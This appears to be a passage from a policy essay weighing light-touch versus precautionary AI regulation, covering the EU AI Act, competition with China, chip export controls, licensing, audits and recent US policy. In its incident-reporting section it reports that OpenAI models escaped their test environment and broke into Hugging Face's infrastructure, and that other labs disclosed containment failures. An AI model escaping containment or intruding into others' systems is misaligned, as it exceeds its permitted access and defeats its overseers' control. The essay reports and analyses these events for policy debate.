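The omnibus did more than deregulate. It also added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain.

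The delay partly supports the critics of early regulation. The Commission postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, so the EU had set deadlines without knowing whether anyone could meet them. But the EU amended the act in less than two years, which is quick for a law that was supposed to be hard to undo. Raposo would answer that postponing a deadline is much easier than changing what the law requires.

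### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Europe builds few leading AI models. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that American organizations produced 40 notable models in 2024, while Chinese organizations produced 15 and European organizations three.

The AI Act can't have caused much of that gap, because it entered into force in August of that year and its duties for general-purpose models began only in 2025. If regulation was responsible, it was mainly through the prospect of the act or through older laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's 2018 privacy law.

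Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, rejects that explanation too. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that Europe fell behind because its startups have to deal with many national markets, weak capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws, and because it attracts fewer skilled immigrants than the United States does. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness supports her point about capital. It found that funds in the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, against 52 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China.

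But Draghi also blamed regulation, and there is good evidence that it does some harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many EU officials seem to agree that the burden is too heavy. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes their support for a plan to "radically lighten the regulatory load".

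Bradford seems to be right about the leading models. They cost so much to develop that a shortage of capital matters far more than a compliance bill of €40,000. The critics have a stronger case about small companies, where the GDPR study found the damage. A common European law may even help with one of the problems Bradford identifies. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (2024), from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors free trade, suggests that the EU's internal market might have fragmented if the EU had delayed.

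### The argument from China

CEPA's *On AI and Tech, the US Must Avoid Europe's Mistakes* warns that the United States could lose its lead to China, and endanger its security, if it copied European rules or paused AI development. CEPA is a Washington think tank with no connection to Westling. The argument needs three premises:

1. It matters which country leads in AI.
2. Regulation would slow American companies enough to cost them the lead.
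3. China does not burden its own companies as heavily.

The first premise is reasonable, given what AI can now do in war and hacking, but a country can lead in AI in several ways. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing that the United States narrowly leads in the most capable models. It adds that Chinese companies are arguably ahead in using AI in industry and in winning users across the Global South. An American law on frontier models would have little direct effect on either of those areas.

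Some rules would slow American companies more than others. Because the American lead is so narrow, a licensing system that delayed every new model by six months might well end it, but a duty to report accidents would not. American companies that sell in Europe also have to comply with the AI Act there, so a lighter law at home would save them only part of the cost of compliance. They may also face similar rules at home. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argued in July 2026 that the laws of three states were together moving American regulation toward the European model.

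The third premise is the weakest. By 2023 China had rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) described, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Its rules for chatbots are stricter than anything in American federal law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a developer must register a model with the government before releasing it to the public. The developer must ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power", and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Some companies waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

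When those rules took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind America's. Chinese developers have since closed most of the gap under regulation that requires approval before release. They might have done so faster without it, and the rules don't apply to models that a company keeps for its own research, so this doesn't prove that approval is harmless. Beijing also screens mainly for political content, so its system is a poor guide to how much a safety test would burden developers.

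In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the belief that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did is "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about the two countries. China has shown that it will hold back its own companies to keep political control, but it is much less certain that it would do so for safety if a rival did the same.

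### Chip export controls

The United States also tries to keep its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Angela Luna argued that these controls had fallen short. DeepSeek had built a model that rivaled the best American ones by adapting open-source models and using its hardware efficiently. Luna concluded that the United States also needed to invest in its own research, talent, data and computing power. She opposed restricting open-source models in response, because American developers benefit from them too.

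Luna wrote that DeepSeek had managed this without the chips that Washington was trying to restrict. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. The controls came too late to stop R1, but they were still hurting DeepSeek.

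In the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026), Luna took the more moderate view that export controls can slow China but not stop it. During the Cold War, Western controls delayed rival countries' technological development but did not keep them from acquiring the technology, and today smugglers and front companies evade the rules. The controls still have some effect because so few countries make chipmaking equipment. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in that market.

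Luna also reports that American firms had 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but this overstates the American advantage. Nvidia accounts for 67 of those 96 percentage points, and it sells most of its chips to other companies, so the figure counts chips by designer rather than by user.

Export controls on chips are themselves precautionary, technology-specific rules, because the government blocks a sale before anyone has misused the chip. They also make American companies lose customers. Luna describes four bills in Congress that would extend these controls, including one to track chips after sale and one to cover access through cloud services. A legislator who opposes AI regulation for fear of losing to China has to explain why export controls are worth the harm to American companies when other restrictions are not.

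## Safety-focused objections: can law wait for the harm?

Westling does not appear to have written about AI catastrophes or loss of human control over AI systems, and no safety-focused critic seems to have answered him by name. Although the 2019 House hearing had a broad title, Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, discussed only fake media. The American Action Forum's compendium sorts its AI work into five themes, none of which is catastrophic risk. Readers can still compare his principle with the safety-focused one, but the two sides were not responding to each other.

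Westling (2020) told the House subcommittee that lawmakers must address "actual harms". "Actual" could mean that the harm has already happened, in which case the law always has to wait for a first victim, or that it is realistic, in which case lawmakers can act earlier if they have evidence. His FCC comments favor the second meaning, since he asked the commission to "accurately weigh these risks" while it was still writing its rule. But his 2019 argument that society adapts to fakes depends on society learning from some early harm. The slowed-down Pelosi video could teach viewers something because it did limited damage.

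Safety-focused writers worry about a first accident that is much worse. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) name three dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, new viruses or bioweapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system does harm on its own and people cannot meaningfully oversee or stop it. Some opponents of heavy regulation have directly challenged such fears. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) called it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

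### When a lawsuit comes too late

Ex post law works well when people can see the harm, a court can remedy it, and whoever caused it can pay. If a delivery robot knocks down a fence, the owner notices, the fence can be repaired, and the robot's operator can afford the bill.

Harm from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may be different. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) warns that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, "might not announce itself". An AI agent might plant a flaw in widely used software, and if nobody finds it for a year, investigators may be unable to tell whose model did it. Damages also cannot undo deaths from an engineered virus.

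The problem of payment is easiest to see in numbers. Take an invented firm worth $10 billion, whose new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- Expected liability: 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million

The firm cannot pay more than it is worth, so it faces only 1 percent of the harm it can expect to cause. Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk for $100 million. Society would come out $900 million ahead, but the firm would lose $90 million by paying for it. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Concern for its reputation doesn't close the gap, because shareholders can't lose more than $10 billion whether the courts take it or the customers leave. (Its managers might still hold back, since they would have to live through the disaster too.)

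The example assumes that victims would always win in court, which makes ex post law look more effective than it is. But it also exaggerates the problem for the biggest developers, because a firm worth $500 billion would face an expected liability of $500 million, half the expected harm. The incentive problem is therefore worst for small companies, which opponents of licensing most want to spare the cost of compliance.

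### Rules that apply before the harm

Licensing is the most demanding alternative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported. Beier and MacCarthy propose requiring a license for every frontier model, based on an audit by an approved outside firm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set the standards. If the government missed a fixed deadline for responding, the audit would count as approved, much as in American merger review. That would limit delay, though an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

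Audits can also exist without licenses. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the law is well designed but doubts that Illinois can make it work, because AI companies pay their auditors and auditors will compete to give them the least trouble. He wants a federal agency to license the auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. He also points out that a disclosure rule alone can achieve little. California makes frontier developers publish their safety plans, and Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a cursory one.

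Incident reporting is a lighter requirement for companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this disclosure with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. A licensing rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

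Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed containment failures. After those disclosures, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group that advises governments, co-hosted an event that August. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (2026) said there that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with a power to investigate serious cases.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would start with a national register. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used and what tests they ran, but would not have to meet any safety standard. She argues that governments now know mostly what companies choose to tell them, which is not enough to decide whether to regulate. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, and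 the government could suspend a registration if it learned of a serious danger. That power would make registration much like a license that the state grants automatically and can take away.

All four proposals single out AI, so they have to meet Westling's test of whether someone could do the same harm without it. The result is mixed for hacking, because criminals already attack hospitals and power grids without AI, though AI may let more of them do it. The test clearly favors an AI-specific rule for loss of control, because no one can cause that harm with older tools and a legislator cannot describe it without mentioning AI.

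### Preparing the government first

LawAI treats uncertainty about a new technology as a reason to prepare. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that the institute summarizes on its website, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock advise governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need.

Bullock argues in a later article that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country will probably need serious regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and authority to carry out. An agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so Bullock thinks Congress should begin now.

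This answers ICLE's argument for strategic forbearance, which also rests on keeping options open. In the earlier made-up example, waiting a year had an expected cost of only $5 million because the legislature could act as soon as it learned the truth. If it had no experts, and the rest of the damage arrived while it was hiring them, waiting would cost $20 million, as much as never regulating. Spending $1 million now on a team ready to act would reduce the expected cost to $6 million.

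The argument depends only on a real possibility of very powerful AI, so readers can accept it without believing any particular forecast. It is weakest where it assumes that an agency with staff and legal powers will wait for evidence before acting. A new regulator may look for reasons to use its powers, and ICLE's scholars fear that rules written early, when officials know little, will stay in force after they know more.

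Another LawAI proposal addresses part of that fear. Congress could pass a safety law now that would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap. In the institute's example, the law would start when an automated system could tell which models it covered, with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per model. Small companies would avoid the heaviest costs, and supporters of regulation would have an enacted law rather than a promise of one. LawAI concedes that a hostile official could delay declaring the condition met.

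### Mythos and voluntary restraint

Supporters of light-touch regulation have a good recent example of a company taking precautions that no law required. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would not release its model Mythos to the public because in-house tests showed it could find and exploit weaknesses in software across the digital economy. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defenses.

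In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) takes the episode as evidence that companies have reasons to police themselves when the stakes are high. He argues that lawsuits would reinforce those reasons and that industry standards would grow out of the cases. He opposes licensing partly because established companies can absorb the cost more easily than startups can. Some supporters of regulation also object to licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* (2024) called it impractical and anti-competitive, but still recommended binding standards and a dedicated regulator.

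Lyons also objects that AI models are not like drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so testers can put limits on its risks, but a model can respond to a nearly endless range of requests, so a safety certificate would give false comfort. That is a strong argument against certificates, but it is in tension with his praise for Anthropic, whose tests did find a danger. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous even if it can't prove that a model is safe. His objection therefore wouldn't apply to a law that required companies to test their models and act on what they found.

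Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute offers a milder alternative in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Most frontier developers have already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models before launch. He sees these agreements as an early warning system that doesn't require a license. In its unsigned comments to NIST, *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), the American Action Forum, Westling's employer at the time, also supported flexible standards for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

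Mythos is an example of one company holding back one model. Londoño himself mentions a rival model with similar abilities, ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, whose maker was free to decide differently. Anthropic also decided by itself when to loosen its restrictions. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic also used its own tests to judge the danger. Hadfield complains that governments know mostly what companies choose to tell them, and her complaint applies to such decisions. An audit with real access to the model would partly address it. A law requiring such an audit would matter most for a company that refused to let outsiders check its work.

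### What Washington did

American policy since 2025 offers a rough test of whether a government can keep to a light touch as AI improves.

| Date | Step | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large spending bill | No: states remain free to write AI rules |
| December 2025 | A presidential order threatens to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy | Yes, in its aim |
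| March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for Congress | Yes |
| June 2026 | A presidential order calls for voluntary government tests of models' hacking abilities | Yes: companies can refuse |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 | No: it works like a license |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Yes, so far |

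The moratorium resembled the "learning period" that Thierer had proposed to Congress that April. According to Bullock, it would have displaced every state law aimed at AI and put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted heavily against that idea, but senators who wanted to protect their states' powers, or who wanted a federal law first, were not endorsing any particular AI rule.

The December order was meant to get a similar result without Congress. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to repeal or narrow AI legislation. It did not stop California, New York and Illinois from building a common set of rules for frontier developers.

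The March framework is the step closest to Westling's approach. In a statement published by ICLE (2026), Kristian Stout, now Westling's colleague, welcomed the framework's focus on "harms rather than speculative risks" and its reliance on existing institutions.

Then Mythos changed the debate, and by May officials were discussing a drug-style approval process for new models. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained of "whiplash" when the White House put off its order on the subject. The order issued in June was much milder and set up a voluntary program under the National Security Agency.

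On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. In practice, Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. A successor, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available. Whether or not the danger justified the ban, officials improvised it under laws that Congress had not written for AI, and gave the company no due process. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI executives who had backed deregulation thought the crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

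Bullock concludes that if Congress passes nothing, the executive branch will keep handling dangerous models case by case. Londoño warned two weeks before the ban that officials were panicking, and he wanted them to keep to the March framework. He may be right about what they should have done, but the evidence better supports Bullock's prediction of what frightened officials will do. A company that wants predictable rules has reason to prefer a modest statute to none.

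The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits and report incidents, and would give CAISI $100 million a year. Its audit requirement is stricter than the EU's rules, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes allow a manufacturer to declare that its own product complies. But the draft does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an auditor finds. It would also protect whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a company might create a serious danger without violating federal law.

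In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock supports the federal rules but would reject the bill as written, because he expects courts to read that phrase broadly. He thinks the preempted laws would include a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes. Many child-safety advocates would object to losing that ban, though Westling and Duan might not, since they advised in 2019 that the technology be left alone.

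The September agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, returned to voluntary measures. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Companies that set their own checks have a reason to keep them easy, and so do the auditors they will pay under the Illinois law.

Self-regulation can also take a stricter form. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that industry and the administration might settle on a body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would be a licensing agency if it could keep a model off the market, even with the industry running it.
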